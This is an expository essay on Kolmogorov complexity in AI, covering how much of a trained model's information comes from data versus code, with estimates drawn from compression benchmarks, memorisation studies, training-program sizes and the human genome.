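*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known case for leaving the complexity to the data, argues that 70 years of AI research favour general methods that use more computation. In 1997 deep search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that had built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision and Go followed a similar course. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

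In terms of the bound, Sutton's advice is to keep K(L) small and let K(D) be large. Legg's theorem supports part of this, because a system that must predict everything up to a high complexity cannot have simple contents, and no elegant theory of space or objects will replace them. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer learning over programming by hand. A system would satisfy it equally well whether an engineer typed in the right billion bits or a training run extracted them from text. Sutton prefers learning because, historically, people who programmed knowledge in by hand kept losing to people who used learning.

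His examples also combine complexity and computation, which the bound keeps separate. In speech recognition, the complexity came from recordings. In chess, Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 program. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible line of play, though it would take far too long to run. Computation could therefore make chess programs stronger without any need for complexity. But no amount of computation would reveal how English words are pronounced without recordings or someone's description of them.

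Sutton has since questioned whether language models follow his advice. He told Patel that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Engineers write very little of a language model's complexity, but other people supplied most of it by writing the corpus. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because experience can provide more data than people can. He also says the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

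Sutton founded Oak Lab in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning while they work. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that any agent always needs to update its approximations because the world is far more complex than the agent. They call this the big world hypothesis.

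Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalise the idea with Kolmogorov complexity. They represent the agent as a finite program running inside a larger computation, its environment. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the environment is an infinite grid of black and white cells, and the agent would be a pattern in a finite patch of it. The environment is larger than the agent however much the agent grows. They score an agent by its "interactivity", which is how complex its future behaviour becomes while remaining predictable from its past experience, and they prove that the agent's capacity limits this score.

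In Lewandowski and colleagues' framework, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could, largely because the score they chose rewards continued adaptation. The result also does not address Legg's bound. An agent that keeps learning can take in complexity from its environment that a frozen model never receives, but it is still a single predictor, and its complexity before it meets the test sequence still limits n. On a problem they built to test continued adaptation, deep nonlinear networks, the kind that language models use, struggled to keep adapting. Deep linear networks, which are mathematically simpler, did better as their capacity grew.

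Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data, meaning data that programs generate, "a big mistake". A generated corpus can add no more Kolmogorov complexity than the generator and its inputs contain, including any random bits. So a short program cannot make itself strong in Legg's sense by generating its own training data. Finzi and colleagues object to this way of counting because a learner with limited computing power may gain useful information by transforming data it already has.

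### Must better models be more complex?

Some readers of Legg go further and argue that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only by being equally complex, so the learned parts of AI systems must become more complex and harder for people to interpret as the systems improve.

The premise is too strong, because the repeating-block program is tiny and learns sequences of any complexity, provided they end in a repeating block. A correct version is about learning all sequences up to complexity n. If the training program and the random seed stay short while n rises, the trained model must become more complex, and the added complexity has to come from the corpus. In practice, though, better models rarely reach a higher n. A frozen model with a fixed window fails to reach n = 560 at any size, so the improvement from one such model to the next cannot be a rise through P_n. A better model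 can even be simpler, as it would be if the networks in the grokking experiment had replaced their memorised answers with a rule.

Fortnow's paper contains the parts of a better argument for expecting growth. You can describe a text x by describing a model μ and then whatever the model fails to predict. This takes K(μ) + log₂(1/μ(x)) bits, where μ(x) is the probability the model gives to the text. By Occam's razor, the best model minimises the expected total. A more complex model is therefore better when it saves more bits on the text than it adds to its own description.

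For example, if a model becomes a billion bits more complex, it must save more than about 0.026 bits per token to justify the increase on a corpus of 38 billion tokens, the size Karpathy used for his larger nanochat run. On a corpus ten times as large, a saving of about 0.0026 bits per token is enough. More text therefore justifies more complex models, as long as the text still has patterns for the extra complexity to capture. This is a reason to expect complexity to grow, but the growth isn't mathematically necessary.

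The inference from complexity to difficulty of interpretation is even weaker. A telephone directory with a million names is very complex, but anyone can read it. Nobody without the key can make sense of a cryptographic generator's output, even though its complexity is low. Legg's theorem limits how short a description of a strong predictor can be, but has no bearing on whether the individual parts of a long description are easy to understand.

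### Which data counts

Another objection to applying Legg's theorem to AI is that it is unclear whether the complexity is that of the program alone or of the program together with its data. According to this objection, the complexity of the program alone would be irrelevant, because an intelligent program can learn by observing the world, while the complexity of the program and its data would have no limit, because the program can always observe more.

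Under Legg's definitions, the answer depends on where the test sequence starts. K(p) covers what the predictor contains at that point, including anything it kept from earlier training, but nothing it observes later. The same computer running the same code can count as L after reading D followed by x, or as M_D after reading x. D adds nothing to the predictor's complexity in the first case, because it is part of the sequence, whereas in the second it is part of the predictor.

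This explains how the interpreter can be so short. It produces a strong predictor when a particular D comes first, which Legg's theorem allows. The theorem rules out a short program that learns all sequences up to a high complexity, including the many that don't start with anything helpful.

A program can therefore gain strength from data, as the objection says, but the theorem is still relevant. Only data from outside the test sequence can raise the limit on n, and it does so by making the predictor more complex before the test begins.

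## How much complexity do trained weights take from data?

Trained weights take almost all of their complexity from data. K(weights | data) is at most about the length of the training program plus the random seed, so if those total a megabyte, all but about a megabyte of the weights' complexity must come from the training text. The total complexity is harder to determine, because only an upper bound is easy to find.

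### Ceilings for a trillion weights

We can estimate a leading model's complexity from Fortnow's rough sizes, assuming a trillion weights at 16 bits each, 100 trillion tokens at four bytes each, and a 1 MB training program. Each way of writing the model down gives a different upper bound on its complexity.

| Description | Rough size |
|---|---|
| The stored weights, 16 bits each | 2 TB |
| Training program, random seed and raw text | 400 TB |
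| Training program, random seed and text compressed as well as the best program compresses Wikipedia | 43 TB |
| The weights rounded to 4 bits each | 0.5 TB, for a slightly different model |

The stored weights, at 2 TB, are the shortest exact description of the trained model. The model could also be described by its training program, seed and training text, but while the program and seed add almost nothing, the text is far too long. It would have to be compressed 200-fold, to 0.16 bits per token, to take up less than 2 TB. The best compressor in the table below needs about 3.4 bits for every four bytes of Wikipedia, which is roughly one token.

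Rounding the weights shortens the description further. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that language models keep much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per weight. But a rounded model makes slightly different predictions, so its size is an upper bound only on its own complexity. To recover the original model, you would also have to store the rounding errors.

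### Why nobody can prove a floor

No comparable lower bound is available, for much the same reason that no program can compute K. Suppose there were a proof that a certain weights file has a complexity above one gigabyte. A program of under a megabyte, containing only the axioms and a proof checker, could search all proofs for the first one showing that some particular string is that complex, and print that string. The string would then have a complexity below a megabyte, so the proved statement would be false. If the axioms prove only true statements, they therefore cannot prove that any string is that complex. This is a version of Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem.

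Counting arguments can show that data has no short description only if the data came from a random source. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, apply one to images with randomly drawn labels. For 50,000 labels from ten classes, the shortest description is almost certainly about 166,000 bits long. The same argument does not work for web text, because people did not write it by drawing symbols at random.

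### Weights as advice

Fortnow's comparison of weights with "advice" helps to explain why the 2 TB description is more useful than the 400 TB one. Advice is the same for every input of a given length. Fortnow puts a leading model's trillion weights between the square and the cube of its million-token input length, which is the modest size that complexity theorists usually allow for advice. That is far too small for a table of answers, since even a two-symbol alphabet allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs of a million symbols. The weights must therefore hold information in a form that the network can use on new inputs.

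Fortnow treats weights as advice partly because nobody could repeat the training for every question. He also observes that models reason better and hallucinate less as they train on more data, and takes this as a sign that new weights amount to a different algorithm, even when the same uniform training program produced them. He admits that the analogy is loose, because advice is defined for all input lengths and a real model has one context window.

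The two descriptions differ in running time. Plain Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so "this program run on this text" counts as a description of the model even though it takes months to produce a prediction. Fortnow works with a version that counts only programs that run reasonably fast. If you require an answer within minutes, the training program and its corpus no longer qualify, and the stored weights are the only exact description left in the table. In that sense the weights hold the results of a long computation as well as information from the text.

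Fortnow also splits up the expected cost of describing a model and then a text. If the text comes from a distribution D and the model's distribution is μ, the total number of bits is

H(D) + KL(D‖μ) + K(μ),

up to small terms. H(D), the entropy, is the part of the text that no model could predict. KL(D‖μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits you pay because μ differs from D. The best model minimises the sum of the last two terms.

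For example, suppose a coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, and you want to describe a million flips. H(D) is about 469,000 bits. A model that treats the coin as fair needs about 531,000 bits more. Adding the number 0.9 to the model takes three characters of code, or 24 bits, and removes the whole excess. Storing one particular run of a million flips would take about 469,000 bits and wouldn't help with the next run. Because μ has to be chosen before the data is drawn, a model can shorten the description by capturing regularities but not by memorising accidents.

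In practice, developers fix the number of weights instead of minimising the sum directly, and the training program then reduces the KL term at that size.

### Charging for each symbol before learning from it

You can describe a trained network without writing down its weights. Statisticians call the method prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Blier and Ollivier imagine a sender who has labelled images and a receiver who has the same images without labels. They agree in advance on an architecture, a training method and a random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels using log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits each for ten classes. Both sides train a network on those labels. The sender then uses that network's probabilities to encode the next block of labels, so a label the network gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and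 the process repeats.

Once the receiver has all the labels, it can also train the final network. The number of bits used to send each label was set before the network had learned from it, so memorising the label afterwards does not shorten the message.

| Bits sent | MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with no model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
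| Weights alone, as 32-bit numbers | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The network behind the last figure classified about 93% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Anyone who has the photographs, the program and the seed can rebuild its weights from 45,300 bits, a tiny fraction of what it takes to store a network of similar accuracy. Under strong assumptions, a textbook formula says that learning d parameters from n examples takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. For 50,000 photographs, that is nearly 8 bits per parameter, or over 100 million bits for a network whose weights take up 428 million. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks don't usually satisfy any of the assumptions.

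The prequential length depends on how well the network learns from little data. In the same experiment, the code length per label fell below 3.3 bits after 1,000 photographs, but the network needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the prequential length as the information in a dataset relative to one learning algorithm, so a better learner gives a shorter length for the same data.

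The length of the prequential code covers both the labels and the network. To separate them, Blier and Ollivier subtract the number of bits the finished model needs to encode the same data. Suppose a model trains on a million tokens and needs 8 bits each for the first 100,000, 5 bits each for the next 200,000 and 4 bits each for the rest, for a total of 4.6 million bits. The finished model would need 4 million, so the estimate for the information in the weights is 600,000 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this as the area between the loss curve and the level at which it settles.

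Finzi and colleagues, who use the same subtraction to estimate epiplexity, say that it isn't rigorous. Both lengths are upper bounds, so their difference could be too high or too low. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the prequential regret, the extra bits that come from having to learn along the way, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. That description length is measured relative to the distribution of parameters that the algorithm would produce from the given inputs. It therefore counts what the labels contributed given the inputs and the algorithm, which is a different quantity from K(weights).

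### A compressed file that rebuilds the network

Fabrice Bellard's text compressor NNCP, described in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (2019), works this way on a real corpus. The compressor and the decompressor start with identical networks. The compressor runs its network to get a probability for every possible next symbol. An arithmetic coder then writes the actual symbol to the file, using about log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol of probability p, and the compressor takes a training step on that symbol. The decompressor computes the same probabilities, uses them to read the symbol from the file, and takes the same training step. With a vocabulary of about 16,000 symbols, an untrained network needs around 14 bits for the first symbol, and the average number of bits per symbol falls as the network learns.

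The file contains no weights, because the decompressor trains its own copy. This works only if that copy always matches the compressor's bit for bit, so Bellard wrote his own mathematical library to guarantee identical rounding on every processor.

A single pass over the text gives a network little time to learn. In *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021), the compressor and decompressor therefore both retrain on text that the decompressor has already recovered. Every 500,000 symbols, the network retrains on the last 10 million, so it trains on each symbol about 20 more times. This takes more computing time but adds nothing to the file. The new version, with 187 million weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 112,219,309 bytes, compared with 128,292,351 for Bellard's 2019 network.

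At 16 bits each, those 187 million weights fill 374 MB. The compressed file and the decompressor together take up 112 MB, and running them on matching hardware reproduces both the whole text and the finished network. The weights' complexity is therefore at most 112 MB, less than a third of their stored size. For the trillion-weight model, by contrast, storing the weights directly gives the lower ceiling. The two models differ in how much text they train on per weight, about 5 bytes for NNCP and 400 for the trillion-weight model. If text compresses as well as it does with NNCP's latest version, the compressed text and the stored weights are the same size at roughly 19 bytes of text per weight.

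Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors on that same gigabyte, a copy of English Wikipedia from 2006, and adds the size of the decompressor to the total. These were among the leading entries in March 2026, with two common programs for comparison:

| Program | Compressed file (bytes) | Decompressor (bytes) | Time to decompress |
|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 | 106,632,363 | 628,955 | 2.8 days |
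| cmix v21 | 107,963,380 | 281,387 | 7.4 days |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | included in the file | 3.1 days |
| jax-compress | 113,393,442 | 60,872 | 1.3 days |
| xz | 197,331,816 | 36,752 | 20 seconds |
| gzip | 322,591,995 | 38,801 | 17 seconds |

Most of the gap arises because the slow programs learn as they run, while the fast ones hardly do. But cmix, which combines the predictions of many hand-designed models, comes within 1% of Bellard's single large network, so deep learning doesn't deserve all the credit.

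The Hutter Prize rewards progress on the same file under limits of about 50 hours and 10 GB of memory, and NNCP takes too long to qualify. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, fx2-cmix set the record in September 2024 with a total of 110,793,128 bytes, and the next winner has to get below 109,685,197. A newer submission, *cmix-obias* (2026), combines the two ways of supplying weights. Its main network learns during decompression, but the program also includes a 23,002-byte correction network that its developer trained beforehand. Including that network reduces the total only if it saves more than 23,002 bytes elsewhere in the file.

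### How many bits a weight can hold

A 16-bit weight may hold less than 16 bits of information about the data. Morris and colleagues measured how much it holds by training models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model can't predict one random sequence from the others, so it can only memorise it.

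After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the model's probabilities, and subtracted that from 704 to get the number of bits memorised. They added this up over the dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The total rose with the amount of data until it levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity. The models had the GPT-2 architecture, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million weights, and each trained for a million steps.

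Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Models trained in a 16-bit format had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per weight, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. The 32-bit versions averaged 3.83, so doubling the storage per weight added only 9% to the capacity. Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 bits per weight overall. They call this a lower bound on what the architecture could store, because training doesn't always find the best weights.

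Other measurements are lower. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per weight when they trained models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated Morris's procedure with random labels instead of random text and found between 0.78 and 0.83 bits per weight, and capacity again grew almost linearly with model size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and found 2.00 bits per adapter weight for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B.

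The adapter study also shows how the counting can mislead. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was pretrained on ordinary text, so it needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, well above 704. Adapter training reduced this to about 840 bits even for random sequences the model hadn't seen, which means it had learned what random tokens look like. The method counts nothing until a sequence takes fewer than 704 bits, so on that model the measured capacity was zero for the largest dataset. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the largest dataset gave the highest measurement, so the true capacity may be higher.

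These numbers vary with the task, the length of training and the starting point. If they carry over to a model with a trillion weights, its capacity is between 0.1 TB and 0.45 TB, out of the 2 TB it takes up on disk. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in Morris's capacity experiment had 20 million weights. Even at the top of the range, the model could hold only about 1% of a 43 TB compressed corpus.

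These experiments seem to supply the missing lower bound on the complexity of trained weights. If x is a truly random dataset of N bits, then N is at most about K(weights) + K(x | weights), so the weights must be at least about as complex as the number of bits they have memorised. The largest model in Morris's published table has 6.86 million weights and memorised 25.1 million bits. Its complexity would then have to be between about 25 million bits and the 110 million bits its weights occupy.

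In Morris's experiments, a random seed determines both the initial weights and the dataset. Someone with the training code, the seed and the dataset's size could regenerate the strings and then the model, so the model's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few megabits and possibly far less. The network stores 25 million bits because training cannot find the generator, a limitation that Fortnow's pseudorandomness theorem formalizes. Kolmogorov complexity and a network's practical capacity can therefore differ by orders of magnitude, and the lower bound on the weights' complexity holds only when the data came from something like real coin flips.

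### Structure, memorised text and noise

Information in the weights could be general structure, such as grammar, or details of particular passages. Both come from the corpus, and the size of the weights file doesn't show how much there is of each. Morris and colleagues separate them by comparing the trained model with a reference model that has learned from far more text. They count whatever the reference model can also predict as generalisation, and only the bits that the trained model saves in encoding the text beyond the reference model's savings as memorisation. For example, a model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have memorised the answer or worked it out, but if the reference model also predicts it, the method doesn't count it as memorised.

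They applied this to web text with duplicates removed. With little text, models memorised more as the dataset grew. Once the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, memorisation fell and predictions on new text improved. One theory is that a full network has to store what passages have in common because it no longer has room for each one separately. With the largest datasets, models completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen. Leading models train on at least 100 tokens per weight, far past this point. But real corpora repeat some passages many times, and the experiment doesn't cover those.

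Blier and Ollivier found a similar contrast between random and true image labels. Ordinary training can make a network memorise random labels perfectly, but this only moves the information from the labels into the weights, so the combined description gets no shorter. When they used a training method that penalises information in the weights, the network stored nothing from the random labels. With the true labels, the weights held about half of the combined description.

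Noise makes up the rest of the file. A trillion random starting values would take up to 2 TB to write out, and traces of them survive training. If the values came from a 64-bit seed, they add 64 bits to K(weights), but a compressor that doesn't know the seed can't remove the traces. Hardware can add more noise. Bellard found that the standard software he used for NNCP v2 gave identical results only on the same hardware with the same software versions. If a large training run isn't exactly repeatable, regenerating its weights would also require a record of every rounding difference.

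Blier and Ollivier describe an experiment that separates the random part of a network's weights from the learned part. It fixes the network's starting point and a small set of random directions, both generated from a seed, and trains only the distances to move along those directions. On MNIST, 290 trained numbers were enough for 90% accuracy. At 32 bits each, the learned part of the network takes up 9,280 bits.

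The boundary between structure and detail is less clear, because in Morris's method it depends on the choice of reference model. The date of an obscure battle counts as memorised if the reference model hasn't learned it, and as generalisation if it has. Choosing a larger reference model can therefore lower the measured memorisation without any change to the weights of the model being measured.

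## How short is a training program once everything it relies on is counted?

The code that people write to train a language model fits easily within a megabyte. The software underneath it takes up hundreds of megabytes, and training also relies on the design of the chips, settings found by experiment and people's ratings of the model's answers. But Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the shortest equivalent program, which could leave out most of the extra software because that software is there for speed. Most of what remains, such as the ratings, is effectively data.

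### Small programs and what they train

Karpathy has written training programs at several levels of detail. Besides microgpt, nanoGPT and nanochat, he wrote *llm.c* (Karpathy, 2024), which trains GPT-2 in the C language without Python. In the table, GPUs are chips that do many multiplications at once, and PyTorch is the library most researchers use to build neural networks.

| Program | Approximate length | What it trains | What it needs |
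|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 lines | 4,192 weights on a list of names, in about a minute on a laptop | Python |
| nanoGPT | 600 lines | 124 million weights, in about four days on eight GPUs | Python, PyTorch |
| llm.c, plain version | 1,000 lines | 124 million weights, very slowly | A C compiler |
| llm.c, GPU version | 2,000 lines | 124 million weights | Compilers for C and for GPU code |
| nanochat | 8,000 lines in 45 files | 561 million weights, in about four hours on eight GPUs | Python, PyTorch, some Rust |

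Less than half of nanochat's code is for the main training run. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes about 1,000 lines that train a model better than the largest GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights. The run takes about three hours and costs $73, compared with Karpathy's estimate of $43,000 for the original in 2019. One number, the depth, sets the model's size. The program multiplies it by 64 to get each layer's width and derives most other dimensions from that.

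microgpt is small enough to add up by hand. At nanochat's average of 40 characters a line, its 200 lines come to about 8 KB. The list has 32,033 names, but the script takes 1,000 training steps with one name each, so it learns from only 1,000 of them. At about seven symbols a name, from an alphabet of 27, those names take about 4 KB to write out. Python stores the finished weights in 34 KB. The program and the names therefore describe the weights in about a third of the space, and the code makes up two thirds of that description. A training program is negligible next to its model only when the model is large.

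Even 200 lines is only an upper bound, since someone may well find a shorter version. *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy on the cut from 243 lines to 200: "Surely this is it now!" *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) explains where the saving came from. Adjusting a weight requires calculating how the loss changes with it, so the program records every addition and multiplication and works backwards through them. In early versions, each operation created its own small function for the backward step. In the final version, each operation stores plain numbers (for a × b, the numbers b and a), and a single loop uses them to carry out the backward step.

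### Libraries, compilers and chips

nanoGPT's 600 lines are about 24 KB of text. According to Karpathy's notes on *llm.c*, PyTorch takes up 245 MB and the standard Python interpreter 107 MB, so the software underneath is about 15,000 times the size of the program on top. Anyone who insists on counting all of it has a training program of about 350 MB.

*llm.c* shows how little of that software the algorithm uses. Its plain version takes about 1,000 lines to do the same calculation as a PyTorch program. Karpathy checks this by giving both programs the same weights and comparing their outputs and loss, then their losses over ten training steps. PyTorch contains operations that GPT-2 never calls and fast routines for many kinds of chip. Neither affects the model's Kolmogorov complexity, because the shortest program that produces the weights would leave them out.

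A short training program can be very slow. On Karpathy's laptop, the plain C version took about 1.45 seconds to train on 256 tokens. At that rate, training on the 38 billion tokens of his larger nanochat run would take almost seven years, even with a network much smaller than nanochat's. The GPU version has about 1,000 more lines and roughly matches PyTorch's speed. Karpathy treats speed and length as a trade-off, and says he may turn down a change that makes the program 2% faster if it needs 500 lines of complicated C.

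The C program still needs a compiler, as a Python program needs an interpreter. The compiler adds the same constant to the total length whether the program trains 4,192 weights or a trillion, so it cannot explain why one model is more complex than another.

Some people would also add a description of the hardware. For Kolmogorov complexity, this only needs to cover what each of the chip's instructions does, which takes far less space than describing the layout of billions of transistors. The layout affects only how long the calculation takes. Rounding is an exception, as it was for Bellard's compressor, so a description that regenerates one exact weights file must include the rounding rules. Almost any sensible rounding will produce a model that is about as good.

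Running a finished model takes even less code than training one. Carlini (2023) wrote a program of about 3,000 bytes of C that runs GPT-2, including the matrix arithmetic and the conversion between text and tokens. It reads the weights and the token table from OpenAI's files. Even the smallest GPT-2's weights take up about 500 MB at four bytes each, so the code is less than a hundred-thousandth the size of the trained model.

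### What a leading laboratory's code might add

Leading laboratories rarely publish their training code, so outsiders can only guess its length. Karpathy lists the differences between microgpt and a system like ChatGPT, and says none of them changes the core algorithm. Much of the list is about speed: doing arithmetic on whole arrays, storing numbers in fewer bits, spreading a run over thousands of GPUs, and answering many users at once.

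Other items do change what the program computes. Newer networks have extra kinds of layer that each take some code to define. They also use a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while microgpt uses 27. The larger vocabulary would probably take less than a megabyte to write out, and a short program can rebuild it from the text by repeatedly merging symbols that often appear next to each other.

Suppose a laboratory's code ran to a million lines. At 40 characters a line, that is 40 MB, or 0.002% of the 2 TB that a trillion weights occupy. Adding all of PyTorch and Python brings the total to about 390 MB, or 0.02%. Even if the weights hold only 0.1 TB of information, the low end of the estimates from memorisation experiments, the code and libraries come to 0.4% of it. Production code is secret, so its length is very uncertain, but the complexity of a large model almost certainly comes from elsewhere.

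### Settings, data selection and feedback

A line count also leaves out things that never appear in the program text or appear there only as a few digits. The sizes below are for a hypothetical large model.

| Left out of the line count | Most it could add to complexity | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tuned settings of four digits each | 170 bytes | Speed and accuracy |
| Choosing 100 million documents out of a billion by hand | 59 MB | Accuracy for a given amount of computation |
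| A million human choices between two answers | 125 KB, plus the questions | Usefulness as an assistant |

The settings, or hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. In nanochat, for example, Karpathy uses a learning rate of 0.3 for the table that turns tokens into numbers and 0.004 for the output layer. Each setting takes only a few digits to write down, but he says that getting them wrong at large scale can waste millions of dollars of computing time, and that the right values depend on the size of the model and the mix of data.

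Data filtering is harder to place because it depends on what counts as the data. If D is the text the model finally trained on, the filter adds nothing to K(weights | D). If D is the raw web, the filter is part of the training program. A rule that removes duplicate pages is short, but a neural network filter adds its own weights to the program, unless the program regenerates them from the filter's training data. The 59 MB in the table is the worst case, in which someone keeps one document in ten without following any rule, and recording each choice takes 0.47 bits on average. Even that is small beside the compressed text, which takes up tens of terabytes.

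After the main run, two more stages of training turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. Karpathy describes the first of these stages as replacing the documents with curated conversations while keeping the same algorithm. The conversations are more data, so they add complexity in the same way as the rest of the corpus.

In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Because the model writes its own training text, the only new information is in the questions and the scores. A person who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit. A program that checks whether a sum is correct supplies no information beyond its own code, because anyone could rerun it. The training may still take a lot of computation. If another model judges the answers, its weights count too, but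 they also came from data.

A million choices between answers can change a model's behaviour more than another gigabyte of web text. A training ingredient's Kolmogorov complexity is an upper bound on the information it adds, but a poor measure of how much it changes the model's behaviour.

### The cost of finding a short program

A short program can take a lot of work to find. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, documents that work. Contestants edit a program to train a 124-million-weight model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

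The record greatly understates the effort, because it omits every failed attempt and most of the work behind the successes. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from and found that techniques taken directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work a 3.0-fold speedup, and ideas invented in the contest a 1.6-fold speedup. So most of the gain depended on research that other people had already done. One of the contest's inventions, an optimiser called Muon, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

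In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, these 77 records achieved almost nothing. The May 2024 program reaches the same loss as the March 2026 one, but takes about 44 minutes longer. The programs didn't get steadily shorter or tidier either. For months they contained a setting that the compiled code silently ignored, until an AI agent called Station noticed it.

AI agents can now do some of this searching. In March 2026 Karpathy gave an agent a small training script and left it to experiment. According to VentureBeat, the agent edits the script, trains for about five minutes, keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls, and otherwise undoes it. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

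If the agent learned only whether each change helped, the script gained about 128 bits, or 16 bytes, of information about training on this text from those two days of experiments. This is the length of a list of the 20 changes that worked, since there are about 2¹²⁸ ways to choose 20 changes out of 700. The agent also saw the size of each gain or loss, which could have guided its next idea. The ideas came from a language model that had learned from a large amount of text. METR warns that such a model's training data may already have included the relevant tricks, so an agent's search may start with much of the answer already known.

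Trying combinations blindly could have taken 2¹²⁸ runs. The agent needed 700 because each improvement helped on its own and the gains added up, so the agent could keep each one and look for the next. A program whose parts are useless until all of them are in place would be far harder to find this way, even if it were very short.

It is uncertain how far improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. VentureBeat reports that all 20 changes transferred from the small model to larger ones. In his account of nanochat, however, Karpathy had concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer", after finding that the best value of one optimiser setting depended on the size of the model. He adds that many ideas, though not all, do carry over. METR also doubts that results at 124 million weights are a good guide to models a thousand times larger.

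When researchers keep the changes that work best on web text, the program comes to contain a little information about web text. The design of microgpt draws on decades of such experiments on text, images and speech. But whatever researchers learned from them has to fit in the code, so an 8 KB script can't contain more than 8 KB of information about data.

### What code size and model size measure

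People who argue about how AI will develop sometimes compare the number of bits in a system's source code (its architecture size) with the number of bits needed to store what it has learned (its content size). They disagree about how much of a future system people will have to write by hand, and growing source code would be a sign that people are writing a lot of it.

Both sizes are hard to pin down. The network of the board-game program AlphaZero takes up around 300 MB, by a loose estimate from its published design. Developers can often shrink a trained network tenfold with little loss in performance, and sometimes a hundredfold if they accept worse results. AlphaZero could make up for a weaker network by searching another move or two ahead, so its content size depends partly on how long it is allowed to search. Developers usually get the small network by training a large one and shrinking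 it, so the small network's size is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

Content size also doesn't measure how much work the programmers did, since changing a network from 10 layers to 100 adds one character of code.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) draw a different conclusion from the same contrast, suggesting that neuroscientists should study how brains develop and learn before trying to describe what a mature brain computes. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that the learning rules of leading systems fit on a few pages. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in a comparable space how it tells a cat from a dog.

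Games illustrate what a compact description would look like. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules for judging a Go position at a glance, despite centuries of instruction books.

The Go example is less relevant than it seems, because perfect play at Go, as at chess, has low Kolmogorov complexity. However, a *fast* evaluator of positions, whose weights replace a computation too long to repeat, seems to have no short description.

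Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example works better. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts can't be calculated from a few rules. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a working model has to get most of its information from the world. They present this as a plausible argument and don't measure the total, but they note that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks for recognising everyday photographs below about 100,000 weights.

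### The human genome as a training program

A person also starts from a compact description and ends up with a large amount of learned detail. The human genome has about three billion letters from an alphabet of four. At two bits a letter, this gives Lillicrap and Kording's limit of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 MB, the figure usually used in comparisons with AI.

The part of the genome that shapes learning must be smaller than that, perhaps much smaller. The genome is highly repetitive, and most of it does not code for proteins, though Lillicrap and Kording cannot say how much the non-coding DNA contributes. They think that most of the roughly 20,000 genes carry no information about the brain. Guesses at what it would take to specify the wiring plan of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, go as low as a few kilobytes, but nobody has measured it. Genome length is also a poor guide to how much information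 a genome holds. Closely related species can have genomes of very different sizes for no obvious reason, and some viruses save space by overlapping their genes, so that one stretch of DNA belongs to two genes.

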